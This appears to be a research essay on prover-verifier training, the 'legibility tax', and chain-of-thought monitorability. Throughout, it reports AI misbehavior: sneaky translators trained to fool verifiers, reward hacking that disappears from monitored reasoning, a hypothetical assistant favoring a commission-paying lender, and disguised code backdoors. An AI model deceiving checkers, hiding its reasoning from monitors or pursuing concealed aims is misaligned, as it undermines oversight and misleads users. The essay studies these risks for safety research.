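Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
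| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, reproduced | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8 percent of the time. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier was improving.

The 56.9 percent follows almost entirely from the 99.8 percent. A translation that keeps the solver's answer is right exactly when the solver was right, so accuracy can differ only through the answers that change. If $a_S$ is the solver's accuracy and $a_T$ is the accuracy after translation,

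$$|a_T-a_S| = |\Pr[\text{wrong}\to\text{right}]-\Pr[\text{right}\to\text{wrong}]| \le \Pr[\text{answer changed}]$$

With 0.2 percent of answers changed, or about two problems in 1,024, the translated accuracy had to lie between 56.8 and 57.2 percent.

Keeping the answer was also easy, because the translator's prompt requires it to use the solver's answer and already fills that answer in on the required last line. A program that pasted the solver's answer under a page of random text would have lost no accuracy either. The result therefore shows that the translator learned to copy a number reliably, which the method requires, but not that it produced a checkable proof.

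The evidence on checkability is limited. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they ran no test with human readers. They also do not report how often the final verifier accepted correct translations of the test problems or rejected wrong ones. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and that a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, brought little visible improvement in legibility.

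The choice of verifier may also have weakened the training pressure to write good proofs. Qwen2-1.5B has about a fifth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, but it is a year newer and may have been at least as good at grade-school arithmetic. A verifier that can solve the problem itself can reward the translator for stating the right number, regardless of the steps before it.

### The library problem

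The printed solutions to the library problem, in which 42 books were borrowed yesterday and three times as many today, are consistent with this worry. Before training, Llama-2-7B answered 126 because it left out yesterday's books. After training, the solver added them and got 168.

The untrained translator turned this into five numbered steps. The first three only restated the problem, but the last two gave both calculations. By round 8, the faithful translator had dropped both the restatements and the addition. Its two-step proof gives yesterday's total as 42 and today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives the answer as 168.

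The sneaky translator's proof from round 8 has the same two steps in nearly the same words, but its last line gives the answer as 126. The working in both proofs fits this wrong answer better than the correct answer, 168, because 126 is the last number either proof derives. To prefer 168, a reader has to notice that the question asks about both days and do the missing addition.

The sneaky proof from before training was much easier to reject. It announced a mistake partway through, reached the correct 168, added another 42 to get 210, and ended by claiming that the verifier would be "absolutely convinced". In this example, training made the wrong proof subtler and removed the one step that distinguishes the correct proof from it. This is one easy problem, and other translations may be better. But Kim and Lee present the correct proof as an example of getting straight to the point, so it is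 reasonable to ask how often translations omit the deciding step.

### The comparison with an ordinary prover

The 34.6-point advantage over the reproduced 2024 game is also hard to interpret because the ordinary prover had no room for rough working before its proof and started every round from a model that solved fewer than one problem in ten. The translator started with the finished work of a solver that had already completed its training run.

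Kim and Lee also stopped the ordinary game earlier, at round 4, because the sneaky prover couldn't match the helpful prover's scores within eight passes through the data. The decoupled game ran for eight rounds. Stopping early was a success in one sense, since the verifier was no longer being fooled, but their helpful prover might have become more accurate with further rounds, as the one in the 2024 experiment did. The reproduction also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, verifier loss and prompts.

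A fairer comparison would start the ordinary prover from the trained solver's weights, so that its accuracy began at 57 percent. Researchers could then measure how much accuracy it lost as its solutions became checkable. They could also give the solver's work to an untrained translator with the same prompt. If the untrained translator kept the solver's answers and its proofs were just as easy to check, the eight rounds of training would have achieved nothing.

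### Counting answers that are right and accepted

Separating solving from explaining may change the form of the loss without removing it. When an ordinary prover can't make the solution to a problem convincing, it may learn to write something simpler and get the answer wrong. On the same problem, a decoupled system gets the answer right but then fails to prove it. Someone who acts only on answers that pass the check has no correct answer to use in either case, but a comparison of accuracy counts only the first as a loss.

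A better measure is the share of problems on which the answer is right and a sound verifier accepts the proof. If $k$ is the share of correct translations that the verifier accepts, then for a decoupled system

$$\text{correct and accepted} = a_T \times k$$

At the equilibrium in Kim and Lee's theorem, $k$ is 1 and the measure equals the solver's accuracy. Any shortfall therefore shows how far a trained system is from the ideal one.

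The published figures don't include $k$, the share of correct translations the verifier accepts, but we can calculate how high it would need to be for decoupling to help. The ordinary prover was both right and accepted on at most 22.3 percent of problems. The decoupled system beats that if $k$ is at least 0.4, since 0.569 × 0.4 is about 0.228. That is a low threshold, so decoupling probably helped by this measure as well. But it would not have removed the loss unless $k$ was close to 1. With $k$ at 0.7, only 40 percent of problems would end in a right answer with an accepted proof, and the other 17 points of the solver's accuracy would be of no use to someone who insists on checking.

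The new measure is only informative if the verifier is sound. A verifier that accepted everything would make $k$ equal to 1 and the measure identical to accuracy. Since trained verifiers make mistakes, researchers should report how many right and how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. They could also set its threshold so that, for example, no more than 1 percent of sneaky proofs pass, and compare systems at that threshold.

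### How large the gap can be

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal precedent for the measure. It defines a model's "verifiability" as the probability that the model gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is correct. If the algorithm accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, a model with verifiability $\beta$ must be right at least $\beta - s$ of the time. If the algorithm never accepts a wrong answer ($s = 0$), verifiability is exactly the share of problems for which the model's answer is correct and accepted.

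Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, one to multiply each input by, chosen so that the two products add up to the answer. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and (−1, 3) is a proof because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. A verifier checks that the answer divides both inputs and that the sum is right, and no false answer can pass both checks. For example, 3 divides both inputs but fails the second check because every such sum is a multiple of 6, and 12 fails the first because it doesn't divide 30.

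A small model trained only to answer was right 99.8 percent of the time. Another, trained on examples of accepted proofs, was right 98.8 percent of the time but proved its answer on only 60.3 percent of problems, which left 38.5 percent of its answers right but unproved. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs raised the proved share to 78.3 percent. The share reached 96.0 percent, the largest improvement, when the model could write intermediate steps before its proof and a simple program removed them before the verifier saw it. Intermediate steps hidden from the verifier can therefore help a model with the proof as well as the answer.

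Even when a model answers a word problem correctly, it may not have a valid argument for a translator to work from. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial grade-school problems for which a program can check every step. On problems no harder than those in training, nearly every right answer came with valid working. On the hardest problems, the model was right 58.0 percent of the time, but 31.6 percent of those right answers had invalid working, so only about 40 percent of the problems got both a right answer and valid working. More than half of the invalid cases had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in a step. In one such error, a step uses the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands and still gets the right total because both are 21.

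Puduppully and colleagues trained another copy on working with a tenth of the tokens shuffled. On the hardest problems it was right 60.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than the first model, but none of its working passed the check. It would be the better solver if judged by accuracy alone. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found a milder version of this in much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers but differed significantly in how often they gave a valid proof. A translator told to follow the solver's reasoning, as Kim and Lee's was, would either reproduce any gaps in that reasoning or have to find a proof the solver never had.

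*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, July 2026) describes a later system that combines a solver and a rewriter on much harder problems. The solver answers the question using web search, and another model rewrites the solution as a chain of small changes, each backed by a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem. Other language models then check each change. If a change fails, the rewriter can repair it or send the problem back to the solver. If repairs don't work, the system declines to certify an answer.

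The solver was right on 155 of 185 expert-level problems (84 percent). The system certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, so only 52 percent of all problems ended with an answer that was both right and certified. The system declined 58 problems that the solver had got right. Nobody had trained the rewriter against a verifier, so checkability training might recover some of those 58.

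| System | Checker | Right | Right and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor model with proofs, Amit and colleagues | Exact algorithm | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same with intermediate steps | Exact algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Word-problem model, hardest problems, Puduppully and colleagues | Program that checks each step | 58.0% | about 40% |
| The same with shuffled training text | Program that checks each step | 60.1% | 0% |
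| Solver and rewriter, Saldivar and Slivinski | Language models | 83.8% | 51.9% |

The language models in the last row are not a sound verifier, so a fair comparison has to count the wrong answers they certify as well as the right ones. Saldivar and Slivinski also asked a single model to judge each answer as a whole and abstain if it was unsure. It certified 134 right answers and 14 wrong ones, while the step-by-step system certified 96 right and 9 wrong. Some of these mistakes are doubtful, because a panel of models found only one of the step-by-step system's nine to be clearly the system's error.

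The errors the researchers planted give a clearer measure of soundness. The step-by-step judges caught 90 of 95 flawed proofs, while a judge reading each proof as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from unstated assumptions, where the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. Rewriting a solution in small steps can therefore make certain errors easier to catch, even if the system rejects many correct answers.

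For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a sound verifier, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. But it guarantees only the formal statement, and a model still has to translate the original problem and argument into Lean's language. *LeanSide* (2026) reports results for a system of this kind on 137 proofs written in ordinary language by participants in its user studies. Experts judged 56 fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to recognize 27 percent of the correct proofs.

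*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains how a correct answer can go unproved. The translation may change the problem's meaning, or the search for a formal proof may run out of time on a true statement. A low value of $k$ can therefore come from the solver, the translator or the verifier, so training the translator better would fix only part of it.

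No published experiment appears to have measured $k$ for Kim and Lee's translator or shown its proofs to people. Both would be fairly easy to do. The final verifier could score the 1,024 existing translated solutions, along with sneaky proofs for the same problems. People with a time limit could then judge three versions of each solution, the solver's, the untrained translator's and the round 8 translator's. The missing addition in the library problem is a reason to check whether the last version is the easiest to judge.

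## Whether a separate explanation can be trusted

Even if people found a translator's proofs easy to check, the proofs might not describe how the solver reached its answers. A proof could be a rationalization, an argument composed afterwards for a conclusion that the solver reached in some other way. The objection goes like this:

1. The translator starts with an answer that it has to defend. Kim and Lee's translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer.
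2. The rest of its reward depends on how convincing the verifier finds the proof. The verifier never sees the solver's working, so it can't mark a proof down for departing from it.
3. A right answer usually has several valid arguments, and the most convincing one may not be the solver's.
4. A reader can therefore learn from the proof that the answer is right, but not why the solver gave it.

On simple problems the proof and the working will probably match anyway, because there is only one natural way to add up two days of library loans, and Kim and Lee's prompt tells the translator to follow the solver's reasoning. But the reward doesn't enforce that instruction. Their figure of 99.8 percent is for answer faithfulness, which is whether the translator's final answer matches the solver's. A translator could have either this or reasoning faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect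 how the model reached its answer, without the other.

Puduppully and colleagues found that a solver's right answers can come with invalid working. On hard problems, a translator may therefore be unable to produce a proof that is both faithful to the solver's working and convincing. Training for convincing proofs would push the translator to repair the argument, which helps readers judge whether the answer is right but misleads them about how the solver reached it.

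The solver's own text can mislead in the same way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that answers "yes" to any question about prime numbers, whatever reasoning it has just written. The solver's text can differ from its internal computation, and a translator adds a second possible mismatch, between that text and the proof.

### When the solver's reasons matter

Suppose a solver that always answers "yes" is asked whether 97 is prime, and a translator writes the proof. Any number below 100 that isn't prime has a prime factor below 10, and none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 97. This proof is valid even though the solver would have said "yes" to any number. The solver would also have said that 91 is prime, but 91 is 7 × 13, so no valid proof exists and a sound verifier would reject whatever the translator wrote. The only people at risk of accepting a wrong answer are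 those who see a run of valid proofs, conclude that the solver understands prime numbers, and stop checking.

Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings, getting a correct answer matters more than understanding how the model found it. They compare legible outputs to the written opinions courts use to support their decisions. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a limit to their argument. An appeal court can check a ruling against the law without knowing the judge's private motives. But when the law leaves the decision to the judge's discretion, a judge with a bad motive can still write a well-argued opinion, so the motive matters.

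Advice can often be justified with true statements that leave out the real reason for it. Suppose someone wants to borrow $10,000 and asks an assistant to choose between two loans. Loan A costs $212 a month for five years, and Loan B costs $313 a month for three. The solver picks Loan A because its training taught it to favor a lender that pays the assistant's owner a commission. The translator then explains that Loan A has the lower monthly payment and leaves more room for unexpected bills. Both statements are true and easy to check, but the borrower never learns about the commission and may not notice that Loan A costs $12,720 in total and Loan B $11,268.

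Code can have the same problem. A program might sort a company's customer records correctly and also send a copy of them to an outside address. The sorting would pass every test, and an explanation of it could be fully accurate without mentioning the copy. In principle a reviewer could find the extra behavior by reading the whole program, but that gets harder as programs grow and as models improve. OpenAI researchers report in *CoT Monitoring* that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents found more complex ways to cheat that were harder to detect.

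These cases differ from the prime number because the checked claim covers only part of what the person needs. "97 is prime" is all that the person asking wanted to know, but a borrower needs to know more than which loan has the lower monthly payment, and a company needs more from a program than that it sorts the records. If a verifier could also establish that the program did nothing else, the solver's purpose would matter much less.

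### Protecting the solver's working

Defenders of separation can answer that the solver's working can serve as a second record alongside the proof. Only the translator is rewarded for looking convincing, so that reward doesn't affect the solver's working. The borrower can read the translation to see the case for Loan A, and a monitor can read the working, which might mention the commission.

Google reported in October 2026 what happened when a model's reasoning lacked this protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

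| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61 percent fall was in suspicious wording, so a monitor that counted suspicious words would have made it look as though cheating had more than halved. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features associated with them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to about 80.

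In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The model whose reasoning was penalized still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning was still useful to a monitor, though less than before.

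The result fits an earlier warning from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

### A reasoner and a face

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar separation for ordinary chatbots. One model, the "shoggoth", reasons to a conclusion. Another, the "face", reads the reasoning and writes the reply that the user sees. Only the face learns from people's ratings of the replies, so any pressure to sound pleasant or harmless should not affect the reasoning. Kim and Lee's design should protect the reasoning in the same way, although its translator has to convince a verifier rather than please a user.

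A second model makes the system more expensive to run, so the proposal is worthwhile only if keeping a single model and grading only its final output doesn't work. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (Drori et al., 2025) tested this simpler precaution on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found that the model's reasoning still changed.

In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word also became rarer in its reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared, although it was relevant to the task and carried no penalty in the reasoning.

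A second experiment by Drori and colleagues was more worrying because what disappeared from the reasoning was evidence of cheating, not a harmless word. They made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly, so the model could pass only by cheating. When they penalized a telltale phrase in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning too, and the model went on cheating just as successfully. They then used a language model to judge whether the output discussed the cheating, instead of checking for the phrase, and the reasoning again discussed it less.

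The judge's penalty lowered the model's average pass rate by 11 points. Training may have been too short, because one run that lasted four times as long reached 87 percent, compared with an average of 82.6 percent for the shorter runs. Drori and colleagues say they didn't have to try hard to get these effects. The word penalties were the first they tried, although they went through a few versions of the judge's prompt before the penalty on the output worked as intended.

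One likely cause is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training a model to write its output differently can also change how it writes its reasoning. Drori and colleagues also point out that the output depends on the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output can reinforce both.

Drori and colleagues tried a simplified version of Kokotajlo's proposal, training together one model as the "mind" and another as the "face". On the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs. They call this some positive evidence for the technique, which seems fair.

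Separate weights for the mind (the model that reasons) and the face (the model that writes the output) don't stop training pressure from passing through the text. If the mind's reward still depends on how the face's output scores, training can favor reasoning that leads the face to write something that looks innocent. Kim and Lee's frozen solver also blocks this route, so it supports the case for separation much better than two models trained together do.

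Both results are inconclusive, but Google's comparison run offers some reassurance to developers who keep a single model. If that run still penalized hacking in the visible output, as seems likely, the penalty had little effect on how often the reasoning mentioned hacking. Drori and colleagues used a small model on artificial puzzles, and the effect they found may be weaker in larger training runs.

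### Other reasons the working may become less informative

Freezing the solver protects its text only from the translator's training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without a written chain of thought, which improved with better pretraining and some architectural changes. The other is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models generated. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

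That conclusion is more pessimistic than the one OpenAI drew from two of its models in December 2025. The result about model-generated text also matters for translators, because a developer might train its next solver on the clear, persuasive proofs that the current translator writes. The next solver could then learn to present its reasoning in the same way, even if that reasoning was never rewarded for looking good.

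There are signs that the decline has begun. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Separation can't offset this decline, because it can preserve only what the solver writes down.

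### Summaries in current products

Several companies already show users a summary of the model's reasoning and withhold the original.

Google made this change to Gemini in 2025, first in its developer API and then in AI Studio, its website for trying out models. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes the full reasoning as essential for finding where a model's logic went wrong, and as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user said the full reasoning often showed that the model had subtly misunderstood a request, and sometimes that it had failed to process a document but written its final output as if it had succeeded. The user called the summaries "fundamentally useless" for catching these errors because they had become variations on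 "I started working on this".

In the same thread, Google promised better summaries and accepted that access to the raw reasoning might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems". It also mentioned "thought signatures", an encrypted form of the reasoning that a developer's program can send back to Gemini in a later turn. The model can then continue from its earlier reasoning, which the developer cannot read.

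By contrast, Anthropic at least for a time used a smaller model to summarize only the longest reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, according to a passage quoted in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. This affected about 5 percent of cases, and users saw the rest in full. The commenter who quoted the passage said it isn't clear from the system cards for more recent models whether this still applies. By 2026 Roytburg and colleagues had left Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study of legibility because the companies' interfaces provided only summaries of the models' reasoning.

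A summary serves a different purpose from a translator's proof and is usually worse for checking an answer. For example, "I tried several possible factors and found a pair that works" could accurately summarize a model's search for two factors of 8,633, but a reader couldn't check anything with it. The proof is the line 89 × 97 = 8,633, which the user will see only in the final response, if at all. A summary can also omit the remark that a monitor most needs. If a model describes its own workaround as "arguably cheating", a summary might say only that the model wrote some code and made the tests pass.

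A summary may be safer than a trained explanation in one respect, because a summarizer whose only task is to condense a text isn't rewarded for making the answer look right, as a translator is. But if a company trained its summarizer on users' ratings, that would create a similar pressure to make the answer look right.

No published study appears to have compared the summaries in these products with the original reasoning. Outsiders can't make the comparison because they don't have the originals. They could run a similar experiment with an open model by planting misunderstandings in its reasoning and having another model summarize it. One group of readers would look for them in the original reasoning and another in the summaries. The forum complaints suggest that readers of the summaries would find far fewer, but people who are happy with summaries have little reason to post about them.

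One argument for hiding a model's reasoning from users is that the company then has less reason to train the reasoning to be polite or flattering. Hiding it isn't strictly necessary, since a company can show the reasoning without rewarding it. But public embarrassment over a strange or offensive chain of thought could tempt the company to start rewarding reasoning that reads well.

### Who can check what

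The table compares the main arrangements. "Signs of purpose" means anything in the working that shows why the model gave its answer, such as a mention of the commission.

| Arrangement | Who can read the solver's working | What the user can check | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model with its full reasoning | Everyone | The steps and any signs of purpose | The same |
| Product that shows a summary | The developer | Any argument in the final response | The steps and any signs of purpose |
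| Solver and translator, working withheld | The developer | The translated proof | The proof, any signs of purpose, and whether the proof follows the working |
| Solver and translator, working released | Everyone | All of these | All of these |

Replacing a summary with a translator's proof would let users check much more about the answer, but they would still depend on the developer to check its purpose. Users of the third arrangement see only outputs, however well the translator writes them. This is a serious disadvantage, since OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

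Companies that don't want to publish the working could show it to an outside auditor, who could look for signs of purpose and test whether the translator's proofs follow the solver's reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* uses a question that would suit such a test, the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimeters. A solver might find the third side by squaring the legs, adding the squares to get 169 and taking the square root, or might recall that it is 13. Both methods give a perimeter of 30 centimeters.

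The auditor would give the translator each version. If the translator produced the square-root calculation both times, its proof would be good reason to believe the answer but no evidence of how the solver found it. If the proofs consistently differed in the same way as the workings across many problems, readers would have some grounds for treating a translation as an account of the solver's written reasoning. The test would still not show whether that reasoning matched what happened inside the solver.

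## When the tax is worth paying

If someone acts on an answer only after checking it, the legibility tax is worth accepting when easier checking makes up for the lost accuracy. Whether it does depends on how many right and wrong answers pass the check and how much harm the wrong ones do.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

Suppose a prover is right on a share $a$ of problems, and a checker judges its solutions correctly a share $h$ of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The user acts on the solutions the checker accepts and throws the rest away. If an accepted right answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong answer costs $c$ and a rejected answer is worth nothing, the average value per problem is

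$$V = ah - c(1-a)(1-h)$$

Three invented cases show how this works.

| Prover | Prover right | Checker right | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-trained | 80% | 70% | 56.0% | 6.0% |
| Legible | 60% | 85% | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Legible, judged slightly better | 60% | 88% | 52.8% | 4.8% |

In the second case, accepting the legibility tax gains nothing. The checker makes half as many mistakes as in the first case, but the prover makes twice as many, so the same number of errors gets through and the user gets fewer right answers.

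With a checker who is right 88 percent of the time, the legible prover gives up 3.2 right answers in every 100 problems and avoids 1.2 accepted errors. This trade is worthwhile if $c$ is more than 3.2/1.2, or about 2.7.

Once $c$ passes 11, even the legible prover's accepted errors do more harm than its right answers do good, and the user would do better to use neither prover. An engineer designing a bridge is far above that limit and needs a much better checker before either prover is useful. If $c$ is below about 1.7, the user does best to accept every answer from the more accurate prover without checking. Someone who wants help with a crossword is probably in that position.

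### The 2024 figures

The second case is close to the 2024 result. Kim and Lee put the first prover's accuracy at 80 percent and that of the second, more checkable prover at 60 percent. People misjudged an estimated 27 to 35 percent of the first prover's solutions and 15 to 19 percent of the second's. The table shows three combinations. Each cell gives the share of problems with an accepted right answer, then the share with an accepted wrong one. The last column is for a hypothetical prover that is as legible as the checkable one but loses only 10 points of accuracy.

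| Solutions misjudged (correctness-trained, checkable) | Correctness-trained, 80% | Checkable, 60% | Hypothetical, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, 15% | 58.4%, 5.4% | 51.0%, 6.0% | 59.5%, 4.5% |
| 30%, 15% | 56.0%, 6.0% | 51.0%, 6.0% | 59.5%, 4.5% |
| 35%, 19% | 52.0%, 7.0% | 48.6%, 7.6% | 56.7%, 5.7% |

On all three readings, the 20-point loss of accuracy isn't worth accepting, however harmful errors are. The checkable prover was wrong twice as often as the other prover, so people would have had to misjudge its solutions less than half as often for fewer errors to get through. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging the other prover's solutions, which is just short of the difference needed.

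This verdict could easily be wrong, because it depends on small differences between approximate numbers. Suppose the checkable prover were right 62 percent of the time and people misjudged 15 percent of its solutions, while the other prover were right 78 percent of the time and people misjudged 28 percent of its solutions. Slightly fewer errors would then get through with the checkable prover, and it would be worth choosing for values of $c$ between about 7.5 and 9.2.

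The result is much firmer for the 10-point tax. On every reading, the hypothetical prover gets more right answers accepted and fewer wrong ones, so it is better for any $c$ at which checking makes sense. In the middle row, 66 percent accuracy would be enough for it to do better on both counts. Better training could therefore change the answer more than a different view of how harmful errors are.

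The calculation also assumes that checkers are equally good at judging right and wrong solutions. If they aren't, the same average accuracy can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose checkers reject most of what they can't follow, and so accept only 50 percent of the correctness-trained model's right solutions and 10 percent of its wrong ones. They are still right 70 percent of the time on a balanced set, but now 40 percent of problems end in an accepted right answer and 2 percent in an accepted wrong one. The legible prover in the second case is then better only if $c$ is below 2.75. If checkers are too trusting instead, and accept 90 percent of the right solutions and 50 percent of the wrong ones, they are also right 70 percent of the time, but the shares are 72 and 10 percent, and the legible prover is better only if $c$ is above 5.25.

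Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that human judgment suffered most on problems the correctness-trained model couldn't reliably solve, which also produce most of its wrong answers. Checkers would probably miss more of those errors than the average suggests, which favors the legible prover. If they accepted 40 percent of the correctness-trained model's wrong solutions instead of 30, the legible prover in the second case would be the better choice once $c$ exceeded 2.5.

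### Errors chosen to deceive

Average accuracy is a poor guide if the model might be trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 programs, one of which contains a back door that the model has disguised as ordinary code. If the reviewer approves that program and judges the other 999 correctly, the reviewer is right 99.9 percent of the time, but the company still has a back door in its software. Soundness matters here, and it depends on the most convincing wrong solution the model can write.

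The strongest reason to accept the tax is soundness, which training against sneaky solutions is meant to improve. But in 2024 people judged sneaky solutions only in the flawed pilot study, with no comparison to a correctness-trained model, so nobody knows how much protection against deception came with the 20-point loss in accuracy.

Legibility could also make it practical for a person to reject any solution they can't follow completely. With a legible prover, this rule would reject few correct solutions, and a deceptive solution would have to be clear at every step and still wrong. The same rule would reject much of the correct work of a prover that writes garbled solutions.

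### More time, outside tests and repairs

The human checkers in 2024 had 45 seconds for each solution. More time would probably narrow the gap in how accurately they judged the two provers' solutions. If it raised their accuracy to 95 percent for both, the legibility tax would clearly not be worthwhile. Checkers would accept correct solutions from the correctness-trained prover on 76 percent of problems and wrong ones on 1 percent, compared with 57 and 2 percent for the legible prover.

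But suppose that checkers' time limits the work, and that reaching 95 percent takes 30 minutes for each of the correctness-trained prover's solutions and 5 minutes for each of the legible prover's. In an hour, a checker can get through 2 of the correctness-trained prover's solutions, for an average of 1.52 accepted right answers and 0.02 errors. In the same time, the checker can get through 12 of the legible prover's, for an average of 6.84 accepted right answers and 0.24 errors. The legible prover is then better unless an error does more than about 24 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

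Some AI-written proofs are already hard for mathematicians to check. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI-generated proof of a problem that its author had failed to solve when he was younger. He and a colleague had the AI look for faults in the proof, and it found none. He suspected that the proof was correct but decided it would be easier to prove the result himself than to work through it. According to Harvard FAS, the organizers of First Proof, an experiment in testing AI on mathematics, found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet and arranged for human referees to check the next batch.

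Legibility matters much less when someone can test an answer without reading the solution. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the factors of 8,633, and the test works equally well however the model found them. A perfect test accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so the two provers have 80 and 60 percent of their answers accepted, and the legibility tax of 20 percentage points brings no benefit.

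Formal proof is making more answers testable in this way. Cook reports in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its proof in Lean, and says the cost of such work has fallen by four orders of magnitude. He suggests using formal verification to confirm that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (an agreement that runs as a program) can't create liability above a certain amount. People may still want a readable argument for other reasons. The mathematician who proved the result himself did so partly because he was dissatisfied with having the problem resolved by a proof like the AI's.

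The calculation also assigns no value to a rejected solution, though a clear mistake is often easy to repair. A reader who sees 5 times 9 written as 36 can correct it to 45 and keep the rest. In the second case, the checker rejects wrong solutions on 34 percent of problems. If people could repair half of those, the share of problems with a usable right answer would rise from 51 to 68 percent, compared with 56 percent for the correctness-trained prover. Repairing about 15 percent of them would be enough to match that prover, assuming people could repair none of its solutions. Repair might be the largest benefit the calculation omits, but contractors in the 2024 experiment weren't asked to find or correct mistakes.

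### Competitive markets and alignment research

A tax that is worthwhile for users may still be too large for a company to remain competitive. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that a performance tax of even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The argument assumes that companies have roughly equally capable pretrained models, that customers care about the capability the tax reduces, and that they can switch easily. A company whose model costs 10 percent more for the same performance could lose many of its customers in the long run.

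Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose conservative safety restrictions also blocked some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and gained wider adoption, though Leike noted that the products differed in other ways. The 10 percent figure is based on judgment rather than measurement.

The argument is weaker if customers value legibility. Leike pointed out that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because it was easier to use. Customers who check a model's answers might likewise prefer a legible model with a lower benchmark score, though those who never check would have no reason to.

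For AI systems that do alignment research, Leike thought that a 10-fold or even 100-fold tax could be acceptable. Everyone benefits from progress on alignment, so researchers ought to share it freely, and a system that produces it doesn't have to win customers from a rival. What matters is whether the total cost fits the budget. Leike considered two ways this might work:

- Each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If that work would cost 1 percent of the new system's development without the tax, a 1,000 percent tax raises it to only 11 percent.
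- A single research effort finds a solution that works for all later systems. The tax is then affordable if the cost after tax is less than the money humanity could raise in time.

The first case leaves less room for a tax than the 100-fold figure suggests. At 100 times its original cost, the alignment work would cost as much as the rest of the system. Leike also warned that the tax must not rise much from one generation to the next, or the costs would compound. In the second case, a 100-fold tax would raise the cost of $1 billion of research to $100 billion. A budget of $200 billion would cover that, but it would not cover research that costs $5 billion before the tax.

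Under the generous assumptions used earlier to convert accuracy into computing power, the legibility tax was 100 percent in the 2024 experiment and 300 percent in Kim and Lee's version. Either tax would be far too high for Leike's competitive market but easily low enough for alignment research.

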